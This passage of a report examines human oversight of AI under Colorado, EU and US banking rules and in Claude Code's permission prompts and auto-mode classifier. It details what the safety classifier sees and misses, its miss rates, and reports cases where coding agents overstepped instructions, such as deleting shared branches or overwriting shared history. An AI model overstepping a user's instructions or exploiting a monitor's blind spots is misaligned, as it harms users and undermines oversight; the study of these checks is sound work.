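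The act also limits how far a vendor can shift the cost of discrimination onto its customers. Courts must divide the fault between vendor and deployer, and a contract can't make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. The vendor of the ranking tool could therefore have to pay if the tool discriminated when used as intended. It may still be able to cap its liability to the customer, since the act doesn't restrict most other commercial terms.

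A vendor can avoid these duties without building anything, though. The act excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for these decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. It also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A vendor could remove the score from its product and leave the recruiter with a summary. That might encourage the recruiter to exercise real judgement, or the summary's wording might influence the recruiter in the same way, but less visibly.

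ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that Colorado has no blanket exemption for decisions that a person reviews. If someone examined every output and its underlying data, then reached an independent judgement, a deployer might still argue that the software did not materially influence the outcome. Under draft rules from August 2026, regulators would have presumed influence where a decision-maker saw a score and the outcome matched it, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). Companies might then have needed to keep evidence of independent judgement. Duane Morris' *Colorado's Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the drafts also gave employers 45 days to complete a review.

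Colorado adopted final rules in November 2026, but enforcement may start later than January because xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is challenging the act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask for an injunction, and that the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act. Until 2030, a company that can correct a violation generally gets 60 days to do so. After that, fines run up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

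| Law | Who has the duty | What counts as proof | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Vendor designs for oversight and logging; deployer assigns competent people | Technical documents, mostly self-assessed, and logs | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| GDPR Article 22 | Usually the deployer, sometimes the seller of a score | The reviewer's authority, competence and actual work | €20 million or 4% of turnover, plus compensation |
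| California privacy regulations | Deployers above certain thresholds | A reviewer who can interpret, analyse and change the result | About $8,000 per intentional violation |
| California SB 947 | Employer | Corroborating information and a written notice | $500 per violation, plus possible damages |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer offers review; vendor supplies documents and instructions | Records kept for three years | $20,000 per violation |

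### Whether the law creates the demand

Vendors were already selling many of these features before the AI Act's high-risk duties took effect. Anthropic's office agent can log who accepted or rejected an action, and Microsoft's invoice agent blocks new suppliers until a person releases them. Ordinary audits and fear of fraud are enough to explain both features, and American customers can buy them too. A vendor that sells worldwide might still design one product for its strictest market, so European law could be part of the reason an American buyer gets a stop button.

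The law's influence is easier to see in compliance software. Monitaur publishes sales material about Colorado's act and the EU AI Act, which suggests that citing specific laws helps sell governance software. This is weaker evidence that the law influences review features inside AI tools. The clearest example of that influence is still medical decision support, where vendors can avoid FDA review if a doctor can examine the basis for a recommendation.

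Legal duties probably matter most for features that protect people who aren't party to the contract. The furniture maker has its own reasons to want payments checked, but few reasons to pay for a screen where rejected applicants can contest a ranking. If the software wrongly rejects a good machinist, the company hires someone else and probably never notices the mistake.

The market for human oversight features could be large. In an OECD survey cited by ITPro, 90% of American managers said their company had at least one tool for algorithmic management, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. But vendors don't seem to see these laws as a sales opportunity. BSA, a software trade group, complained that California's bill would create "yet another framework" for automated employment decisions.

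### Whether mandates buy more than a signature

The main objection to these laws is that they reward companies for having a reviewer rather than for catching errors. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once somebody reviews the AI's work.

Defenders of the AI Act can answer that its drafters anticipated the problem, because Article 14 names automation bias and Article 26 requires human overseers to have competence, training and authority. Colorado's wording goes further by excluding a reviewer who defaults to the system's output. The Uber ruling shows that judges can examine whether a claim of human review is true.

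Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the Act's mention of automation bias achieves much. The Act requires providers to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, which is hard to enforce, and the paper argues that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes. A recruiter who has to review 200 CVs by noon may know about automation bias and still follow the tool's ranking, and the deployer sets that deadline, not the provider. Article 26 requires deployers to give reviewers the "necessary support", which a regulator could reasonably read as including enough time.

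*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but checking whether recruiters notice a bad ranking requires a test with planted errors, repeated whenever the software or the workload changes.

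Regulators may not have the staff for that. Colorado's legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for 2026–27 to implement the act, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies got time to correct a violation. The report doesn't have to include how often a human review changed a decision.

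## Supervision of AI models in banking and insurance

Bank supervisors are better placed than most authorities to check whether human review works, because their examiners regularly inspect banks and read internal records. Three US federal agencies do much of this work: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In April 2026 they replaced their long-standing guidance on checking models and left generative AI out of the new version. If banks had wanted human review mainly to satisfy supervisors, some of that demand should have faded afterwards.

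### How a bank checks a model

Model risk management is the work a bank does to avoid losses and bad decisions caused by faulty or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the current American text, describes its usual parts. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, with enough information to understand each one's risks. Validators normally examine a model's design, data and test results before anyone uses it. The bank then monitors the model, because it can perform worse as customers or markets change.

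In a hypothetical example, a bank's model predicts that 200 of 10,000 small-business loans will default, but 320 do. A validator finds that the developers relied on data from years of low interest rates, and wants the bank to stop using the model for large loans. The developers may defend their work, and the lending department won't want to lose business. The guidance therefore calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to find the fault, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made.

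Validators review the model itself, unlike someone at an approval step, who reviews individual decisions. The bank may then rely on the model for thousands of decisions that nobody checks one by one.

The agencies' original guidance dates from 2011. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had trusted models that underestimated how many things could go wrong at once. The 2011 text covered independence in detail, including reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The 2026 text is less strict about who validates models and makes quality depend on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure".

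### Why a bought language model is hard to validate

If the same bank buys a language model to answer customers' emails about their loans, the validator can't examine the model's design properly, because vendors often keep their code, data and methods private. The guidance acknowledges this problem for all vendor products but still expects banks to understand how a product works and test its performance. With a language model, that mostly means sending it questions and judging the answers.

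Email replies are harder to judge than loan predictions because a reply can quote the right interest rate but leave out a deadline, whereas a borrower either defaults or doesn't. Someone has to decide what counts as an error and then read enough emails to count the errors. The agencies define a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", so a tool that writes email replies would fit the definition poorly even if the agencies had never mentioned generative AI.

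A vendor can also update the underlying model after the bank has validated the product, and the earlier test results may then no longer apply. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that one-time validation may not be enough for systems that give varying answers or that change with new prompts and updates. The bank may not know whose model it is using, since many software vendors build on another company's AI.

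These difficulties give banks a reason to ask vendors for more than a log. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests contract terms on audit rights, notice of material changes, incident reports and liability for unauthorised actions. Notice of each change would be particularly useful, because the bank could rerun its tests before customers saw the new version. A bank that can't get such terms might instead have employees approve each email.

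### What the agencies changed

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance and several related documents, including a 1997 OCC bulletin on credit scoring. The Federal Reserve calls the replacement SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. Orrick notes that the agencies previously considered their guidance most relevant to banks with at least $1 billion in assets. They now expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion.

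The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from its guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also states that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance, even for the models it covers.

Two footnotes limit the change. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. They also expect a bank to use its own risk management to decide the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative and agentic tools remain subject to the general expectations that apply to banks. An examiner therefore couldn't criticise the bank with the email assistant for departing from SR 26-2, but could still object if nobody had tested the assistant and it was misinforming borrowers.

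In October 2025 the American Bankers Association, the banks' trade body, told the White House that the model guidance predated recent technology and needed updating, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). After the agencies revised the guidance, the association's president, Rob Nichols, said the old version had created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and made it harder for banks to innovate. He also welcomed the exclusion of generative AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026).

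The American Banker piece agrees that the 2011 guidance didn't suit language models, but calls it risky to remove a framework without replacing it. It notes that agents often work in chains, so one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. Under the old guidance, each model had an owner and an independent validator, but it is harder to say who is responsible for a chain. The piece also says the US Government Accountability Office considered the 2011 guidance effectively a rule. If so, banks had treated it as compulsory for years, and the promise of no criticism was a larger concession than it would be for ordinary advice.

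The agencies said they would soon publish a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request formally invites comment and creates no new duties. On 9 July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies appear not to have issued it by late November.

The FDIC published its own request that month, about its examinations of banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the agency asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from controlled experiments, and how they should assess a bank's response to AI threats. FedScoop's summary mentions no question about human review.

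### Examiners kept asking

Supervisors kept asking about AI after April. In June, Reuters reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had started asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked about human oversight, vendors and "kill switches" to shut a system down. One person told Reuters that AI now comes up in every bank examination (CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*).

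By October, all three agencies were asking how banks monitor and approve agents' actions, whether they can audit an agent's decisions, and whether people are still involved in the important ones, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither the OCC nor the Federal Reserve commented, but the reports agree with what the OCC published soon afterwards.

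On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. The title follows a recent executive order that adopted "super intelligence" as the federal government's term for AI, so the framework covers ordinary office tools too. *Super Intelligence* tells examiners to consider what would happen if a tool failed, how much it can do by itself and how closely people oversee it, rather than how advanced it is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The April guidance excludes most rule-based software, so the new framework addresses a risk that the older approach could miss.

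The framework has four illustrative risk tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 4, the lowest, covers tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money. The email assistant might start near the lowest tier if it only drafted general replies for staff, and move to a higher one once it could read account records or waive a fee by itself.

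According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the OCC also says that a useful reviewer needs expertise, information, capacity and the authority to reject, change or halt an action. The article adds that oversight may be less effective when reviewers approve actions in high volume or monitor them with too little time to step in. An examiner who followed this advice would ask how many approvals each employee handles in an hour, which a bank would find harder to answer with a policy document.

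National Law Review advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important actions, including the inputs, the software the agent used, the approvals and any overrides. The default log from Anthropic's Cowork agent wouldn't be enough, because it leaves out prompts and the details of each action. Banks therefore have a reason to pay for fuller audit trails or change the settings on their existing ones.

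The OCC's framework doesn't bind banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. Several law firms still tell banks to prepare for questions based on the framework, and Steptoe warns that merely naming a reviewer may not count as meaningful oversight. The OCC used AI to help write the framework and states that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content.

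The Conference of State Bank Supervisors also released an AI framework for state examiners on 16 September. It includes document requests, questions about AI inventories, and supplements on vendors and model risk for nonbank companies. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* emphasises that each state decides how much of it to use. Alabama will include the framework in bank examinations from 2027, without creating new requirements, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations*.

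### What banks did after April

There is little public evidence of how banks responded to the change in guidance. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) summarises an OCC report from the spring that described banks as taking a measured approach to AI and keeping people in their workflows. Goodwin wrote in May, only weeks after the change, so the OCC report probably reflects habits banks had formed under the old guidance.

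Some advisers expect firms to keep their old practices. *SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13*, published by judeper, contains template answers for firms that use Microsoft 365 Copilot. In them, the firm tells examiners that it still applies the 2011 principles to generative AI. This is an individual's project, and it doesn't show that any bank has used the answers. But it suggests why a bank might keep a policy that its supervisor has withdrawn. Examiners will still ask how the bank tests its AI, and a familiar method is easier to defend than a new one.

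The American Banker piece claims that most institutions already have an AI committee, a list of approved tools and a ban on all others, though it gives no figures. It argues that these measures are not enough unless the bank can prove that employees follow them. Michael Woodbridge, a cybersecurity partner at the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton, told Reuters in October that companies often adopt AI faster than they can put controls in place, a concern that may benefit his firm.

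The April change is therefore a poor test of whether supervision creates demand for review. The agencies withdrew the written guidance, but their examiners kept asking about oversight, and the OCC had a new framework within seven months. A bank that kept its sign-offs may have done so to satisfy an examiner, to avoid losses or because nobody had rewritten the policy. The most useful figure would be how many banks let agents act without approval before and after April, but public sources don't show it.

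Examiners may also have less power to act on the answers. In October Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Her concern was cyberattacks, but the same limits could affect an examiner who thinks a bank's reviewers are approving too quickly. Patrick Harker is more optimistic, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

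The agencies' guidance on vendors may provide a better test. In September 2026 the agencies proposed replacing the 2023 version, which they said had led some banks to apply heightened oversight to every vendor regardless of risk. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that banks could match their checks to the risk of each relationship and accept some remaining risk. Failing to follow the new guidance wouldn't by itself trigger supervisory action. The agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

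If the agencies adopt the proposal and banks then send shorter questionnaires to vendors of high-risk AI tools, supervision probably led banks to ask many of the original questions. Shorter questionnaires for low-risk vendors would be weaker evidence of this, because the proposal is partly intended to reduce them.

### Singapore and the United Kingdom

In its guidelines on AI risk, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) asks financial institutions to apply controls in proportion to their use of AI and the risks it creates. A separate framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, gives more detailed advice on how to authorise and record an AI agent's actions and when to pass them to a person. Failing to follow MAS guidelines generally carries no penalty in itself, but a firm's compliance can affect how MAS assesses the firm's risk.

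Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, describes both documents in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times. He would save human judgement for cases such as a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient, partly because people can account for most of the cost of running a bank's AI service agent. He wants banks to find out where reviewers catch serious problems or change what the agent does, and where review only adds delay. He accepts that a bank may still need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

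British officials seem more sceptical of checking individual outputs. The Risk.net article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider such checks inadequate for managing generative AI. They want a firm to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as it would have before using AI.

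These remarks aren't rules, but British banks must by law name senior managers who answer personally to regulators for their part of the business. The manager responsible for the email assistant would have to decide how to test it, which emails staff should read and when to switch it off. The bank would also need to give that manager the power to refuse the product, to avoid creating another moral crumple zone.

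### Brokers and insurers

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, requires them to supervise their business whatever technology they use. Its 2026 oversight report lists agents that act without human approval among the risks of AI, and suggests that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop and how to track what agents do. These suggestions create no new duties, but a firm that let an agent send unsuitable recommendations to clients could still breach the supervision rule.

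The states are the main regulators of insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin calls for insurers to have a written programme for governing AI. It takes effect only in states that adopt it, and even there it mostly explains how the regulator will apply existing insurance law. Michigan has since used similar language for other financial companies. The Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that Michigan expects these companies to have a written AI programme and to make decisions that are not "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory".

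The NAIC bulletin treats the extent of human involvement in the final decision as one of several factors that determine how strong an insurer's other controls should be, but it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. An insurer could put a claims handler at the end of the process and argue that its software therefore needs less testing. That argument would be reasonable only if the handler caught most of the wrong denials.

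Several states have been testing an NAIC evaluation tool during 2026. Examiners use it to collect information from insurers on how many AI systems they use, how they govern them and how the riskiest ones work. This gives examiners a starting inventory, much like the one a bank keeps of its models. To judge the claims handler, they would also need a sample of denied claims and someone qualified to decide them again.

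## Permission prompts and automatic approval in coding agents

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of people who approve a coding agent's commands, using cases with known errors. An examiner would need the same kind of test to learn whether a claims handler catches wrong denials. Anthropic used its results to justify making automatic approval the default in Claude Code, and within two months it had extended that default to its business customers.

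### How Claude Code asks for permission

Suppose a developer at the furniture maker asks Claude Code to fix a fault in the web shop's checkout. The agent reads files, changes a few lines, runs the tests, installs a missing package and sends the new code to the company's shared repository. In Manual mode, it can read the project's files freely, but it asks the developer to accept or refuse most actions that edit a file, run a command or use the network. According to Anthropic, these prompts can add up to hundreds of security decisions a day.

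Anthropic's documentation describes six permission modes:

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files in the project folder | The developer decides at a prompt |
| Accept edits | Also edits files there and runs common file commands | The developer decides at a prompt |
| Plan | Reads and explores, then proposes a plan | Edits normally wait until the developer approves the plan |
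| Auto | Reads files and edits those in the project folder | A classifier decides |
| Don't ask | Reads files and does whatever rules allow in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass | Almost everything | A few drastic deletions still bring up a prompt |

Developers and administrators can also write rules that override a mode. An allow rule approves a kind of command in advance, an ask rule brings up a prompt even in auto mode, and a deny rule blocks the command in every mode. Allow rules can be much broader than they look. A rule that covers only the project's test command is fairly safe, but one that covers any command starting with "python" lets the agent run any Python program it writes, including one that deletes the customer database.

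OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent, has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. Anthropic treated these as the counterparts of auto and bypass when it commissioned a comparison in July 2026. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so any ranking of the two products may already be out of date.

### Why few prompts get a careful answer

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%. The increase could mean that people were paying less attention, that newer models proposed fewer bad commands, or that Anthropic counted differently.

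Anthropic attributes the 97% approval rate for permission prompts to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that sets in when someone has to approve many mostly harmless actions. Anthropic concedes that most commands are harmless, but people who have already allowed their routine commands no longer see prompts for them. The commands that still prompt them should be riskier than the agent's commands in general, which makes the high approval rate more worrying.

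Many developers have gone further and largely switched the prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of people using the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run practically any command.

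A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and for the developers running them, automatic approval adds a check. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container (a sealed-off workspace) without internet access. Some of these sessions may have run in such environments.

The first time someone uses bypass mode interactively, Claude Code shows a warning and asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without checks. Later sessions skip the warning. The developer accepts responsibility with a single click, much as the driver would in Tesla's turn-signal proposal, but unlike the driver, the developer has chosen to go without checks.

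Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, though not necessarily because the plans are dangerous. The menu below a plan lets the developer approve it or keep planning and tell Claude what to change, so someone who likes most of a plan but wants the checkout button somewhere else may well reject it. People may still read plans more closely than permission prompts, because a plan describes the whole task and determines whether they get what they wanted. Approving the plan may also be their last decision before the code is finished, since the first option on the menu usually switches the agent to auto mode.

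### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the deny, ask and allow rules, but ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run anything. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder. The developer can review those edits later in the project's version history. The classifier decides whether to allow nearly all other actions.

The classifier compares each action with what the developer asked for. In an example from Anthropic's engineering post, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project), and the agent tries to delete them from the shared repository. The classifier would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

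The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent reads. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead it to approve a bad command, and malicious text on a web page can't influence it directly. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't identify the source of a detail. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

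In the March version, a fast filter gave a yes or no and erred towards blocking, and a slower step then reasoned about whatever the filter had stopped. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the slower step cut the share of harmless actions that were blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

Adding the second step also let more dangerous actions through. Among 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which the agent overstepped its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% (about nine cases) with both steps. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Asking the agent to clean up a pull request, for instance, doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history.

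When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the developer gets prompts again. Developers can also set limits by telling the agent, for example, not to send code to the shared repository. The classifier enforces these limits, but the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

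In the March post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, so whether it is a good default depends on how many people check that carefully.

### The test with planted commands

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research company, to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

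Anthropic reports the totals and the cases in which only one of the two stopped the command. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

A company that used both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. The testers caught six of the commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all commands. Six is too few for a precise estimate, but the result gives little reason to expect that people who click through prompts will make up for what the software misses.

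Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may also be a selection effect, if testers who approve commands quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, or expected a test environment to be harmless. Reducing the number of prompts alone would probably not have made them good reviewers.

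### How far to trust the result

Anthropic funded and published the study, and it benefits when customers leave its agent running longer. Its announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were to spot.

The testers also had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk has a better reason to read the prompt and knows which server is live. Developers at work could therefore catch well over 13.6% of dangerous commands. But they may also be in more of a hurry and have already clicked through thousands of prompts.

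The planted commands were probably easier for the classifier to catch, because it looks for actions that don't fit the user's request. In real failures, the agent's mistake often arises from the task itself, like deleting the wrong branches during a clean-up. The 52 cases from March are closer to this kind of mistake, and the classifier missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the planted commands. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different versions of the classifier. Some of the 52 cases came to light because an employee had refused the action, so people working on their own projects do sometimes stop an agent that goes too far.

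The published results also don't include the number of harmless commands that the testers and the classifier refused during the study. A reviewer could catch every harmful command by refusing all commands, but the agent would then be unable to do its work.

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

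These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that out of 10,000 sessions in each mode, the safety systems flagged 100 manual ones, six of them seriously harmful, and 300 automatic ones, seven of them seriously harmful. Auto mode would then have the lower percentage (2.3% against 6%) but one more seriously harmful session. The developers who chose auto mode before it became the default may also have been doing different work from those who used manual mode.

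Anthropic had outside firms attack auto mode and reports that it did well after some improvements. But no independent team seems to have repeated the comparison with human reviewers, so Willison still lacks the additional outside confirmation he wanted.

Even if developers at work caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop only 54%, compared with the 83% that the classifier caught in the real cases from March. The classifier is therefore probably better than most people at answering prompts, but the study doesn't show that it is better than a careful developer who knows the system.

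### What customers still approve by hand

In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which Anthropic published on the same day as its data, three customers describe how they use auto mode. Anthropic presumably chose satisfied customers, but they are fairly specific about what they still check themselves.

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, had started building his own version of auto mode before it was released. Nuro's engineers hated answering permission prompts, but the company considered skipping them altogether too dangerous. Zhou's program sent each pending action to a small AI model, approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack. He dropped the project when auto mode came out and now uses auto mode for all his coding. One night an agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. He still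 switches to interactive approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, and he reads each review before it goes out.

Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May included an action the classifier blocked. The figure does not measure how many of those blocks were correct. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer there, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". He turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand.

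Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Evan Magnussen, who manages its platform engineering, has set his own copy not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. He says the company is confident in this arrangement because it has standard workflows and records of what the agents do, and that letting everyone build their own without such records would be very dangerous.

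All three men save their attention for actions that affect other people or live systems, where mistakes are hard to undo. This fits the market view better than the approval rate does, since these customers want a person to decide when the loss could be large. It also fits the automation view, because they are happy to leave everything else to software.

Anthropic says that auto mode users at business customers that have adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests. This figure counts proposed changes whether or not they are useful, and a developer can raise it by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. A team that used to review 100 pull requests a week would have 125 to review, so some of the time saved on permission prompts would have to go into reviewing finished code.

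### How the enterprise exception ended

Business customers at first had to opt in to Claude Code's auto mode, but it is now the default for some of them. When Anthropic launched it in March 2026 as a preview for Team customers, an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). In June, customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services could opt in. On 14 August, auto mode became the default on individual and Team plans for anyone who hadn't chosen another mode. It stayed optional "for now" for Enterprise and cloud customers, to give their administrators time to review the change.

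The exception lasted about six weeks. According to Anthropic's changelog, auto mode became the default for customers using outside cloud services on 25 September and for every plan and provider on 28 September. The new default applies when a developer works with Claude Code directly and nobody has set a different mode.

Some developers complained about how they learned of the change. Ganglani's (2026) late-November blog post, *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, argues that teams' protection may have weakened without anyone approving it. The post calls the change quiet, which isn't entirely fair. Anthropic had announced its plan in August and promised to notify Enterprise administrators first, and Claude Code shows a notice the first time it starts in auto mode by default. However, the developer sees that notice, not the security department. Vonk (2026) had chosen auto mode months earlier, but in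 *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* he still distinguishes that choice from a default, which also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

Two kinds of session still start in Manual mode. The first is any session at an organisation that Anthropic has set up to comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, although developers there can switch to auto or bypass mode. The second is an unattended run, in which a script starts Claude Code and nobody is there to answer prompts. In these runs, Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program has approved it. Some unattended runs started in auto mode from 29 September to 16 October, but the changelog doesn't explain why Anthropic changed this back.

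Anthropic is repeating the sequence in its other products. On 22 October it said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on individual and Team plans, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for them.

The published data cover only Claude Code and may not carry over to office work. If a clerk asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, a payment to a fraudster's account looks exactly like what the clerk requested. A classifier that compares the action with the request could easily approve it.

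### Review, or notice and control

The enterprise exception gave business customers time, advance notice and a way to refuse the change, but it did not improve the approval step. Administrators can set one starting mode for the whole company, turn auto mode off or block bypass mode. Most of this is central control, which IT and security buyers also ranked above approvals in the surveys.

Since 15 October, Claude Code's exported logs have recorded whether a decision on an action came from the classifier or a fixed rule. Before that, an auditor couldn't easily tell which it was, even though auto mode had been the default for Team customers for two months.

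Individual developers want notice too. In *Claude Code*, Alders (2026) objected to a July release in which the agent could carry on if nobody answered its question within 60 seconds. He also complained that Anthropic documented the feature only after releasing it. Developers who don't know about the timer can't control whether the agent continues while they are away.

Some organisations also seem to want human review. An organisation can require a person, rather than the classifier, to approve each use the agent makes of a particular connected service. For example, the furniture maker could let the agent change code automatically but require a person to approve each use of the payment system. The exception for HIPAA organisations suggests that some regulated customers wanted to keep the prompts, or that Anthropic expected they would.

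Large companies may still want people to approve commands, even though the broader exception has ended. Any company that cared strongly could have set Manual mode as its default before 28 September and noticed no difference. The share of Enterprise customers that did so or turned auto mode off would be the most useful figure, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published it.

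## Review of AI-written code inside companies

When a coding agent works in auto mode, the finished pull request may be the first thing a person reads. If the furniture maker's agent rewrites part of the web shop's checkout overnight, someone reviews the proposed change in the morning and decides whether it goes live. Software companies reviewed code this way long before AI, mostly by choice, so code review is a good example of how businesses respond when voluntary review starts to slow them down.

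### What code review is for

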